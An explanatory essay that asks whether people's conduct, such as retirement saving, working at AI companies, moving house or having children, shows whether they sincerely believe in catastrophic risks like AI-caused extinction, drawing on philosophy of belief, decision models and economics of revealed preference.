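# Inferring a person's sincere beliefs about catastrophic risk from their conduct

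## What it means to believe sincerely in a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill or ruin a large part of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Few people can check a warning about such a risk for themselves, so many ask whether the person giving it believes it, and judge by how that person lives. The question comes up often in the dispute over AI, where researchers and company heads estimate the probability that their own field will cause human extinction, and most of them continue to work in it.

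The psychologist Paul Bloom describes hearing a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct in ten years or so. The professor got laughs with a story about an AI that uses bitcoin to bribe people online into making a supervirus. Bloom later asked him whether he saved for retirement or his children's education, and the professor avoided answering. Bloom guessed that the professor had seen where the conversation was going and did not want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

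### The argument from conduct

Bloom's suspicion rests on an inference that people draw all the time, the argument from conduct:

1. If this person really believed that the catastrophe was likely, he would do X.
2. He does not do X.
3. So he does not really believe it.

A person's stated belief about a catastrophic risk is what he says he believes, in public or in private. His credence is how probable he thinks the catastrophe is, from 0 to 100 per cent. A stated belief is sincere if he really holds it, so that it matches what he expects to happen. A gap is a difference between what the stated belief seems to call for and what he does. An observer can see what the person says and some of what he does, but has to infer his credence.

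Both premises are open to doubt. Bloom never learned whether the professor was saving. He inferred the conduct from a dodged question, then inferred the belief from that conduct. The professor might have dodged the question because he saves, because he has stopped saving and his family resents it, or because he does not discuss money with strangers. On the conditional in step 1, *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), a psychology paper, notes that journalists and lay observers often assume that beliefs are the main drivers of behaviour, while psychological theories have not accounted for when a particular belief influences behaviour. The conditional also makes assumptions about what the person wants, what he thinks X would achieve and what he can bring himself to do. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that real believers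 do X more often than pretenders, so the absence of X is some evidence of pretence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often real believers do X, which critics rarely check.

One of the argument's two common targets is the person who warns. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Sean Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, some readers attributed the post to a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a wish to raise AI companies' share prices. Others thought the belief had to be a pretence because anyone who held it would be bombing data centres instead of posting. This version of the argument leaves out every moral objection to bombing.

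People also doubt the sincerity of those who build what they call dangerous. *Making Sense of the Death Race* has the fullest list of examples. It appears on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about AI. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Bridge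 engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, so Amodei's lower figure is ten thousand times their limit. Yudkowsky and Soares report meeting many people who doubt that the executives can be serious.

People who disagree about nearly everything else use the same inference. A sceptic uses it against the person warning of the danger, in order to dismiss the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger overwhelming, use a form of it against the builders. The two cases also differ in what a sincere believer is expected to do. The warner is usually expected to change something in his private life, such as his savings, which would leave the danger about where it was. The builder is expected to stop building, and if he goes on, he may by his own account be adding to the danger.

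A person who believes that AI poses a catastrophic risk may still help build it if he thinks that his being there reduces the risk. Goedecke explains that many people in the field expect the first superintelligent system to prevent all later ones, and think that only a well-designed superintelligence can keep humanity safe in the long run. Someone with those beliefs has a reason to build, so the builder's version of step 1 is false of him. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), joined the company's board, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His stated reason, which Goedecke quotes, was "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Critics and admirers can't infer much from the appointment about whether he means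 this, in either direction, without knowing what he thinks a board member can change.

If carrying on as normal counts against a person's sincerity, changing one's life ought to count in its favour. Futurism's *AI Death Cult* reports that Soares told The Atlantic he had given up saving for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, left mainstream research to work on safety and built an institution outside the companies he warns about. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* says this makes him harder to accuse of performative caution. A changed life may be stronger evidence than an unchanged one, because hardly anyone would wreck a successful career for a belief they did not hold, whereas plenty of people keep paying into a pension out of habit.

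### Belief as readiness to act

The classic argument for inferring belief from conduct comes from "Truth and Probability", which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Ramsey proposed to measure the strength of a person's belief by how far the person is ready to act on it. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, which they take for granted. A person may never have occasion to act on a belief and still be ready to. Ramsey compared this readiness to arsenic, which is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does.

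His example is a traveller who comes to a crossroads, thinks that one road is probably right and takes it. Some way off across the fields he sees a man who knows the way. Should he walk over and ask? Let $p$ be his credence that he is on the right road, $r$ the value to him of arriving at the right place, $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, and $c$ the trouble of the detour. If he presses on, he can expect $pr + (1-p)w$. If he asks, he gets $r$ for certain, less $c$. At the longest detour that he would just put up with, the two are equal, which gives

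$$p = 1 - \frac{c}{r - w}.$$

Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 100 to him, arriving at the wrong place is worth nothing, and he would give up at most 20 to make a detour. His credence is then 80 per cent.

Now suppose an observer thinks the right destination is worth only 40 to the traveller. From the same behaviour, he will calculate a credence of 50 per cent. His observation and arithmetic are correct, but he has misjudged what the traveller wants, and an act always reflects both a belief and a desire. Bloom faced the same problem. Before he could use the professor's pension to assess the 99% figure, he had to calculate separately what a pension was worth to a man who gives himself a 1% chance of drawing it.

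Later philosophers widened the range of things a belief makes a person ready to do. Gilbert Ryle's 1949 example was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. A skater who believes this will say so, agree when others say so, and draw conclusions from it. He will also skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn people. Eric Schwitzgebel builds on this account in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) and considers what to say about a skater who does only some of these things.

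The skater may fail to warn the others because the sun is in his eyes and he cannot see them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. In either case, his silence is not evidence against his believing that the ice is thin. But if every missing reaction can be excused, we can no longer predict anything from the claim that he believes it. Schwitzgebel offers only a rough rule, which is to reject an excuse once accepting it would make the generalisation useless, and he leaves the details for later. The rule is still useful in arguments about catastrophe. Defenders of Bloom's professor can explain away any savings he has, his good spirits and his evasiveness one at a time, and each explanation may be fair. Somebody should then ask them what the professor would have to do before they would agree that he did not believe it.

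### When judgement and conduct disagree

Schwitzgebel is most interested in honest people whose conduct goes against what they say. One of his invented characters, Kaipeng, has become a Stoic. He sincerely and repeatedly judges that death is not bad, and can recite the arguments, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the thought of pain. Another, Ben, reads an email saying that his usual bridge will be closed for a month. He understands it at once, but drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. A third, Juliet, is a philosophy professor who defends the intellectual equality of the races with real conviction, yet is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark. All three could know that their conduct conflicts with what they say.

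Kaipeng says that death is nothing to fear but acts afraid of it. The professor at Bloom's festival says that everyone will die soon but may show the opposite inconsistency by acting as though death were far off.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that belief follows considered judgement, the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. In two 2008 papers, Gendler used the word "alief" for the habits, automatic reactions and associations that drive the rest of a person's behaviour and that they cannot switch off. Her best-known example is a visitor who steps onto a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon and shakes despite knowing that it will hold. On this account, the professor might believe in extinction while his alief is that next year will be much like this one. Zimmerman supports the position by observing that it would be silly to call a man like Ben ignorant, or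 to reason with him about the bridge, since he already knows. It would be just as silly to give the professor a reading list on AI risk.

Schwitzgebel answers that people in these cases can be criticized for what they believe as well as for how they act. Ben can reproach himself for stupidly thinking that the bridge was open, and Kaipeng's fellow Stoics can accuse him of wavering. The professor's family could likewise fairly ask him whether he believes any of what he says.

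David Hunter argues that conduct determines what a person believes, so someone who consistently acts against what he professes does not believe it and in fact believes the opposite. Brie Gertler holds that such a person believes both. Darrell Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, defends the view that a person's credences change with the setting. A man who professes that death is not bad may have a high credence in that claim in the lecture room and a much lower one when his own death is close. If Rowbottom is right, the professor could be sincere both when he says 99% and when he fills in his pension form. The 99% could accurately report his credence on stage, in front of a laughing audience, and still be a poor guide to his credence when he fills in the form.

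Schwitzgebel thinks all of these answers are too tidy. He compares belief to being tall or being honest, where some cases fall in the middle and a flat yes or no misdescribes them. Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, so whether to call her honest depends on who wants to know and why. Juliet believes in equality if the question is which side she will take in a debate, but a black student deciding whether to take her course should hear a different answer. Something similar holds for the professor. A journalist looking for a panellist to argue that AI will kill everyone can safely say that he believes it, but a bank that wants to predict what he will do with his money should look at his accounts.

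Part of the disagreement is over what the word "belief" ought to cover. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Jack Marley-Payne argues that when people's words and actions conflict, we have to choose whether belief's tie to speech or its tie to action is part of what belief is, because it can't be both. Intellectualists choose speech and conscious judgement. Schwitzgebel has since argued for action in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, partly because a demanding notion of belief directs attention to what people ought to care about most, their overall way of acting in the world, and encourages them to examine themselves. His argument is about which notion is more worth having. A critic who says "you don't really believe this" can therefore be right in Schwitzgebel's sense even if the person isn't lying, and saying which sense is meant would shorten many disputes over sincerity.

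### Beliefs that stay in their setting

In a 2014 paper, Neil Van Leeuwen, a philosopher who studies religion, proposed that some of what people call belief is a different attitude, which he called religious credence ("credence" here does not mean probability). He distinguished it from factual belief, which guides behavior in every setting. Someone who believes that there is a step outside the door will lift his foot whether he is at a party, at a funeral or half asleep, and will drop the belief when he sees that the step has gone. A religious credence guides people in particular settings, such as a ritual, helps to mark who belongs to the group, and resists ordinary evidence. Van Leeuwen drew on fieldwork among the Vezo of Madagascar, who were more likely to say that a dead man's mind goes on working after hearing a story about his tomb and the rites owed to him than after hearing one about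 his corpse.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier drew a similar contrast for conspiracy theories in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An employee who has seen his boss shredding documents tends to keep quiet because he fears for his job or even his life. People who say that the CIA arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001 describe a murderous and all-powerful agency, yet they say so openly and don't seem to expect it to come after them.

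People who warn of extinction on panels and in certain circles, but not at home, may still hold an ordinary factual belief, if Neil Levy is right. In his 2017 reply to Van Leeuwen, Levy reviewed a large body of psychological research and concluded that ordinary factual beliefs also depend on their setting, and often fail to guide thought or action when nothing brings them to mind. A belief in extinction may therefore have no more influence on the weekly shopping than the belief that the sun will one day burn out. Mercier's contrast does not carry over easily either. The man who accuses the CIA ought to be afraid to speak because of what his own theory implies about the CIA, but a theory that a future machine will kill everyone, whether or not anyone speaks, gives nobody a reason for silence. What a sincere believer would do depends on the content of the particular belief.

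### Lying, half-believing and not feeling it

Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private and what their brains actually anticipate happening to them "can often come unglued". The remark helps to distinguish several findings that the phrase "he doesn't really believe it" treats as one.

If a professor says on stage that there is a 99% chance of everyone dying, but privately thinks the idea far-fetched, he is lying, and his audience learns nothing from him about what he expects. A milder liar thinks the chance is 30% and says 99% because it makes for a better panel. He is still misleading people, but a 30% chance of everyone dying is horrifying, so showing that he exaggerated does not show that he is unworried. The usual argument from conduct treats belief as something a person either has or lacks, so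 people who make it tend to move from "he can't believe 99%" to "he believes nothing of the kind" without noticing the step.

A half-believer tells himself the same thing he tells his audience, so questioning him would not expose a lie. But what he concludes when he thinks about the risk differs from what he expects the rest of the time. He may put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, yet promise his small daughter a car for her eighteenth birthday without thinking of that figure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people who spoke of AI as a world-ending issue in 2015 were half-believers. Such people could follow the arguments, but they did not believe the conclusion in the way that one believes in looking for traffic before crossing a street. A half-believer's stated belief is not fully sincere, because it does not match what he expects, but it would also be wrong to call him dishonest.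 His audience can trust him as a guide to the arguments but should be wary of his probability estimate.

Someone can be fully sincere in believing in a catastrophic risk without being visibly upset about it. His thoughts and expectations agree, and he has planned around the catastrophe and would not be surprised by it. His lack of distress reflects his temperament.

If Anyone Builds It itself does not keep the last two of these separate. It quotes Altman's quip, from before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably finish the world off but that "there will be great companies" before it does. It finds no grief or horror in the quip, which the economist Bryan Caplan would call a "missing mood", and infers that Altman was not picturing his friends dead. The book labels this inference a guess, and it may be right about Altman. As a general method it is weak, because it infers an absence of expectation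 from an absence of feeling, and Ramsey had already noticed that people can be quite certain of things that stir no feeling in them.

Their own page contains a good counterexample. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 encounters with anaesthesia ended in death, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades, over a hundred times higher than it is now. Anaesthetists openly acknowledged this and studied it extensively, but they had grown used to a rate that compared well with the rest of medicine, and they saw each death as a misfortune nobody could have prevented.

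People who build AI can have motives to overstate or understate how likely they think a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that executives in 2015 had a reason to exaggerate, because they could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. They also see a motive to play the risk down, and think a figure like 20 per cent sounds like what someone says when they can't deny a risk but don't want to alarm anyone. A critic who shows that a chief executive's stated number is insincere therefore still has to find out whether the real one is lower or higher.

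### Sincerity, its rivals and the truth

A person's conduct may not match his stated belief because he is insincere, meaning that he does not hold the belief or holds it less strongly than he says. Temperament can also explain the gap, since lasting traits such as calm, an appetite for risk or a dislike of standing out can keep a real belief from showing in what someone does. A person may also have a principled objection and refuse to do something he believes is wrong, even if it would help. Or he may be acting strategically, choosing his words or deeds for their expected effect, as when a campaigner keeps up a conventional life so that officials will go on listening to him.

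Explaining a person's conduct can show whether he is sincere, but not whether the danger is real. *If Anyone Builds It* describes Thomas Midgley Jr., who insisted that the lead he worked with was safe and gave himself lead poisoning with it. His conduct showed that he meant what he said, but he was wrong. Someone who sincerely warns of a catastrophe can also be wrong, even if he sells his house and gives up his career over it. An impostor who collects speaking fees for describing a catastrophe may be right that it is coming.

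A listener who cannot judge the arguments for himself has to rely on the speaker's word, so the speaker's sincerity matters to him. If an expert's expectations in a field tend to come true, it is useful to know what the expert really expects, but the listener can use that only if the expert doesn't hide it. Goedecke separates the question of whether the people who warn about AI are sincere from whether they are right. He has followed them for his whole adult life, and he thinks they have earned the right to be treated as sincere by setting out their beliefs for more than two decades, including years when the subject was pure science fiction. He is conflicted about the danger himself, but in the end goes with his intuition that it is too silly to believe.

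## Working out what the belief should lead a person to do

An observer who wants to test someone's stated belief should work out what a believer would do before looking at how the person lives. Critics who start from the conduct tend to notice something the person hasn't done and then decide that a believer would have done it. If the professor in Bloom's story had given up his pension, a hostile listener could have asked why he was still paying off a mortgage. Writing the prediction down first guards against this, and often the prediction is that a believer will do nothing unusual.

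An observer cannot predict what a person will do from his estimate of the risk alone. The observer also needs to know what the person values, what options he has, what he would have to give up for each, and how much each would change the probability of the catastrophe. A foreign minister and a baker may both put the chance of nuclear war this year at 10 per cent, but only the minister can do much about it.

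### When an act is worth doing

Write $\Delta p$ for the efficacy of an act, $V$ for the value the person places on avoiding the catastrophe, and $C$ for what the act costs him. The act is worth doing when

$$\Delta p \times V > C.$$

His credence enters this condition only as a ceiling on $\Delta p$, since he cannot expect to remove more risk than he thinks exists. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent and believes that nothing he does will alter it. His $\Delta p$ is zero, so the left-hand side is zero however much he values avoiding extinction, and we should not expect his belief to lead him to act against the catastrophe. His neighbour puts the chance at only 2 per cent but thinks a year of her work would reduce it to 1.9 per cent. She should do the work if avoiding extinction is worth more than a thousand times as much to her as the year.

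Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, makes the comparison for a whole country. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. For the share $s$ of national income that a country should spend on reducing the risk, he derives

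$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk, $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption (about 180 for an average American), and $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when everybody spends 1 per cent more on reducing it. With a risk of 1 per cent and an $\eta$ of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so the country should spend a little under 2 per cent of its income. Jones's fuller model, with his central assumptions, gives 15.8 per cent a year for a decade. But if $\eta$ is zero, the country should spend nothing, however large the risk. Jones also finds other scenarios in which a country should spend nothing, mostly when the risk is low and spending hardly reduces it.

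*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe, reaches similarly large figures. Even at a risk of about 1 per cent, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate it. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero, a shortfall the paper calls colossal.

People could sincerely believe in the risk and still leave this shortfall, because both papers are about what one decision-maker should spend on everybody's behalf, and an individual faces a different calculation. Suppose that 340 million Americans each gave $1,000 and that this cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Each person's chance of survival would rise by half a percentage point, which is worth $50,000 at $10 million a life, or 50 times what they gave. If only one person gave $1,000 and the effect were proportional, the safety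 he gained would be worth less than a fiftieth of a cent to him, so a selfish man who sincerely put the risk at 1 per cent would keep his money.

If he cares about every other American as much as about himself, his $1,000 is worth $50,000 to him again, because the same tiny reduction in risk now counts 340 million times. Most people are somewhere between these two cases, so a critic who says a believer would give his money away assumes something about the believer's altruism as well as his credence. The critic also assumes that there is something worth funding.

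Similar arithmetic applies to the engineer who stays at an AI company. If he thinks the company would replace him within a month with someone equally good, resigning has almost no efficacy and costs him a salary. If he thinks he makes the company's systems safer, resigning has negative efficacy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, warns instead that people who go into AI to help end up by default working mostly on making the systems more capable, which adds to the danger. He may well be right, but a test of the engineer's sincerity has to use the engineer's own estimate of what his resignation would do. If that estimate is foolish or self-serving, he is mistaken about efficacy but may still be sincere about the risk. An observer should ask him for the estimate early, though, because almost anyone can find a reason why something he does not want to do would be useless.

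A person can adapt their own life to a catastrophe without changing how likely it is, for example by spending their savings early or leaving a city they expect to be bombed. Credence matters directly to these acts, because the benefit a person can expect from adapting depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is. Critics ask most about acts of this kind, especially retirement saving.

### Saving for retirement

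Imagine a worker whose life has two periods of equal length. He earns all his money in the first and lives on his savings in the second. Savings earn no interest, and he values a pleasant year in retirement as much as a pleasant year now. He puts probability $p$ on a catastrophe that kills him just before he retires. What share $s$ of his earnings should he save?

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to him as he gets richer. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which doubling his spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether he starts poor or rich. He then chooses $s$ to maximise

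$$\ln(1-s) + (1-p)\ln s.$$

The first term is what he gets from the money he spends now. The second is what he gets from his savings, multiplied by the chance that he lives to use them. At the best choice, a little more saving would cost him exactly as much as it brings in, so $1/(1-s) = (1-p)/s$, which gives

$$s = \frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

Many people fear poverty more than the logarithmic saver does. Economists measure this fear by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithmic saver. At 1, halving someone's spending doubles the value of an extra pound to him, and at 3 it multiplies that value by eight. The worker with a risk aversion of 3 saves according to $s/(1-s) = (1-p)^{1/3}$. Jones assumes a value of 2 and *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes 1.5, so both fall between the values used in the two columns below.

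| Credence that he will die before retiring | Share saved, logarithmic utility | Share saved, risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 9% | 32% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |

A worker who thinks he has a one-in-five chance of dying in a catastrophe before he retires should cut his saving by a ninth if his utility is logarithmic, for example from £9,000 a year to £8,000. With a risk aversion of 3, he should still save nearly £8,700. Nobody looking at his bank statements would notice the difference, because people's incomes, patience and employer pension contributions vary far more than that. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe would lower the logarithmic saver's saving rate from 50 per cent to between 47 and 43 per cent, assuming that every catastrophe Amodei has in mind would kill the saver before he retired.

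Saving is therefore a test only of extreme credences. The pension question is fair to Bloom's professor, and to few others, because at 99 per cent he should have cut his saving by about two-thirds even if he dreads poverty. It would be unfair to expect an empty account from someone who says 20 per cent.

The $p$ in the model is the chance of not reaching retirement, which differs from a best guess about when the catastrophe will come. A 30-year-old may think it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone by 2045 and still see a 40 per cent chance of a normal old age. After a week of AI announcements in 2024, one contributor to the forum thread *No one in my org puts money in their pension* regretted every payment he had made into his retirement fund. He explained that his median date had hardly moved, but the late end of his range had become earlier. Under the model, the late end is the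 right part of the forecast to consider.

People who expect drastic change have worked out simpler rules. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers), suggests that people estimate the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. If the probability is 50 per cent, a person in the model would save 25 per cent of earnings under this rule, whereas even the logarithmic saver would save 33 per cent. The post acknowledges that a person who wants to be equally sure of not running out of money should save somewhat more than the rule suggests.

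People who believe in a catastrophic risk but still pay into a pension usually explain that they are planning for the case in which they survive. In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) says that he expects serious changes from AI within two to five years, and that he takes this seriously in his job detecting dangerous pathogens. At home he saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raises his children for a world roughly like that of the recent past. He argues that if everyone ends up rich or dead, his savings won't matter much, so his personal choices matter most in futures where AI is no bigger a change than the internet.

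The reply is sound, and the model already accounts for it. Saving wouldn't help him if the catastrophe killed him, so the second term counts only the future in which he needs the money, weighted by $1-p$. That weight shrinks as his credence in the catastrophe rises, so planning for survival justifies saving something at any credence short of certainty, but at 99 per cent it doesn't justify saving the full normal amount.

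*Rational retirement plans*, a forum post, advises against saving for anything more than twenty years off. One commenter objects that even if AI kills everyone in 99 per cent of futures, you will experience only the remaining 1 per cent, and in many of those you will want something to live on. This argument implies that the saver should ignore $p$ and put away half his income whatever he expects. It fails because he is alive now in all of those futures and would enjoy money spent today in every one of them, while he will probably never get to use what he saves.

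There are better reasons to save more than the optimal amount in the model. In the model, money has no use before old age, but real savings can pay for a career change or a year off to work on the problem. An American who empties a retirement account early loses 10 per cent of it, plus taxes, which Mowshowitz considers a modest price if the world is visibly collapsing. Although he thinks a catastrophe from AI is very likely, he advises worried readers to save most of what they would otherwise have saved.

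The return on savings also affects how much a person should save. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* advises people in their thirties or younger to spend a dollar today rather than hold it until after 2050. A commenter answered that if $1,000 might turn into $1,000,000 by 2040, he would probably want to save it. Which of them is right again depends on the saver's tastes. Suppose savings grow tenfold between the two periods. The logarithmic saver still saves the same share, because the growth gives him more reason to save but also makes him richer in old age, and the two effects cancel. The saver with a risk aversion of 3 and a credence of 50 per cent cuts his share from 44 per cent to 15 per cent, because a small amount of savings will now support him comfortably. Somebody less worried about poverty than either would save more, as the commenter probably would.

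People may also stop saving for retirement because they expect abundance. Elon Musk has called retirement saving irrelevant for this reason, and Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks AI and robots will make work optional within 10 to 20 years and money meaningless. Since someone who has stopped saving may either agree with Musk or expect to be dead, an observer would learn more by asking what he did with the money. Someone who expects to die has a reason to see the Himalayas this year, while someone who expects abundance might as well wait, because, as *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* notes, the trip will be cheaper and easier afterwards. The post suggests that effective altruists should give the spare money away while it can still make a difference.

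### Moving house and having children

Whether to move depends on numbers that people can sometimes estimate. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a good record, put the risk of dying in a nuclear attack on London at about 24 in a million over the following month. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of roughly ten hours of life. For most people, the lost work and inconvenience of a month away from home would far outweigh that, and the group did not recommend leaving.

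If a Londoner would lose the equivalent of 100 hours by spending the month away, and leaving would remove the whole risk, he should go only if he puts his chance of being killed above about 1 in 4,400. If leaving would remove only half the risk, because he might not get out in time or might starve in the countryside, the threshold doubles to about 1 in 2,200. Someone who accepted the forecast and was thoroughly frightened by it should have stayed in London, and so should someone who never thought about the war, so an observer could not tell which of them he was looking at from the fact that the person stayed.

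By October the estimate was much more worrying. Samotsvety guessed that readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours by staying for the next one to three months, and warned that such figures vary more from person to person than the probabilities do. The group said it would change its advice and recommend leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. A person who had endorsed that rule beforehand and then stayed after such a strike would have needed to explain why.

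None of this applies to someone who fears that AI will kill everybody. Moving to a remote island would not help him if the island is no safer than London, so we should expect him not to move even if his fear is sincere. A person who fears an engineered pandemic, or a war set off by AI, has more reason to consider buying property in New Zealand.

Whether to have children depends much more on values. Mowshowitz tells people who share his fears to have children, because he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. One reader of the same post has decided against it because he doesn't want his children to die early. The two may have similar fears but disagree about whether a short life is good for the person who lives it. Someone who thinks a life cut short is nine times as bad as a full life is good should not have children if they put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent,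 but a person who thinks even a short life is good on balance has no such threshold and may want children at 90 per cent.

What a parent hopes to get from having a child also matters. Kaufman says that if he were deciding now, he would ask how much of his wish for a child depended on distant things such as grandchildren or seeing the child grow up. He thinks the prospect of powerful AI could be a reason either to wait or to have children sooner. *Raising children on the eve of AI* quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, people should be doing sensible and human things when it came, such as bathing the children. So when a man who is worried about catastrophe has a baby, a critic can infer something about his values but very little about what he expects to happen.

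### Why conduct alone cannot fix belief

In the table of saving shares, a logarithmic saver with a credence of 20 per cent and a saver with a risk aversion of 3 and a credence of 50 per cent both save 44 per cent. An observer who knew exactly what a man saved, and knew that he had worked it out perfectly, still could not tell which of the two he was. More observations of his saving would not help. Ramsey's traveller posed the same difficulty, and economists have argued about it for decades.

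Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. According to this doctrine, a person's choices show what he prefers, and many economists once hoped it would let them avoid talking about minds. Hausman thought its defenders had started from a reasonable worry about testing theories and ended with an unreasonable ban on mentioning subjective states. In game theory, for example, what a player does depends on what he expects the others to do, so his move reveals his preference only to someone who already knows that expectation.

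In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) treat beliefs and preferences as real things that nobody can observe directly, much as physicists treat electrons. They reject the view, which a stubborn defender could take, that beliefs and preferences are merely a convenient way of describing behaviour. On that view, a sincere belief would be nothing more than the conduct. The question whether the professor means what he says, and the worry that his conduct might mislead people about the answer, make most sense if Dietrich and List are right.

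*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three want only money for themselves, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group of three, the proposers differ in how likely they think the other player is to refuse a low offer.

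| What the proposer expects | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance, rising to certainty at half the money | One quarter | Half |
| Chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty at half the money | Half | Half |
| Chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty only at the full sum | Half | Two-thirds |

Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are entirely selfish. An observer who sees an even split therefore cannot tell whether the person is fair or is selfish and expects a smaller offer to be refused. Someone who gives nothing to prevent a catastrophe is equally hard to interpret, because he may think the catastrophe is unlikely, think the money would be wasted, or not care much what happens to other people.

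Manski also describes a mistake that critics of catastrophe warnings are liable to repeat. Economists who study why young people go to college have to assume something about what those young people expect to earn. If a researcher wrongly assumes that they take their own ability into account, he may also wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. A critic who believes that giving up flying would do a great deal for the climate can make the same mistake when he sees a climate scientist board a plane. He assumes that she shares his estimate, but she may think that one passenger makes no difference.

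Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on people who never make mistakes. Real people often make mistakes, which gives the observer one more unknown.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem came from AI, where researchers would like a machine to learn what people want by watching them. The paper describes a person by a set of goals and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Some planner connects any goals to any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the goals.

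When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out, and they find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The professor might have no goals and just do what he does. He might be perfectly rational, with the single goal of doing exactly what he does. Or he might want the opposite of everything he does and be perfectly incompetent at getting it. A program can build each of these from a record of his behaviour with a few extra lines. If a sensible account of him fits, then an account that reverses every goal and uses a planner that reverses them back fits equally well and is about as simple.

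The sensible account, in which he wants roughly what other people want and has the usual weaknesses, is probably longer, because it has to say how strong each weakness is and when it shows. For instance, it would have to say that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about length as a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments, and their measure of simplicity depends partly on the choice of programming language. The proof that any goals can fit any behaviour does not rely on the conjecture or on that measure.

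In some work on goals and planning, false beliefs are treated as defects in the planner. Someone trying to infer a credence therefore has to separate at least three things: what the person expects, what he wants, and how well he acts on both. If he doesn't do what the belief seems to call for, any of the three may be responsible.

### What the observer has to add

People often infer one another's beliefs correctly from conduct, so they must be adding assumptions to what they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. Most people assume that a stranger wants to live, loves his children, would rather not be poor and manages his money about as well as his neighbours do. Under those assumptions, it is odd for a man who says he will certainly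 be dead in ten years to buy a thirty-year annuity.

Such assumptions can mislead even when they are widely shared, and people from different places do not always share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A critic who argues from someone's conduct ought to state his assumptions, so that the person he is criticising can object to any that are wrong in their case.

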